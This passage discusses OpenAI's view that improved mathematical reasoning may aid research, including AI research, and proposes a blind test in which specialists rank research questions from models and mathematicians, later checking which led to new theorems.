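OpenAI also expects better mathematical reasoning to help with other research. In May it wrote that AI was about to take a serious role in the creative parts of research, especially AI research. It was more cautious about judgement, and wrote that people still choose the problems that matter, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next. If general ability closes the gap, models should become good at those tasks too, without a separate reward for each.

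Mathematics would be a useful place to test this, because models are already strong there. Researchers could ask successive models for definitions and open questions in an active field, mix these with suggestions from mathematicians, and have specialists rank them without knowing the source. A few years later, they could check which suggestions had led to new theorems. If models kept getting better at proofs while specialists continued to find their questions dull, that would be strong evidence against the view that general ability is enough. If the questions improved as well, the test would still be worth repeating in philosophy, where no later theorem can show that a question was good.
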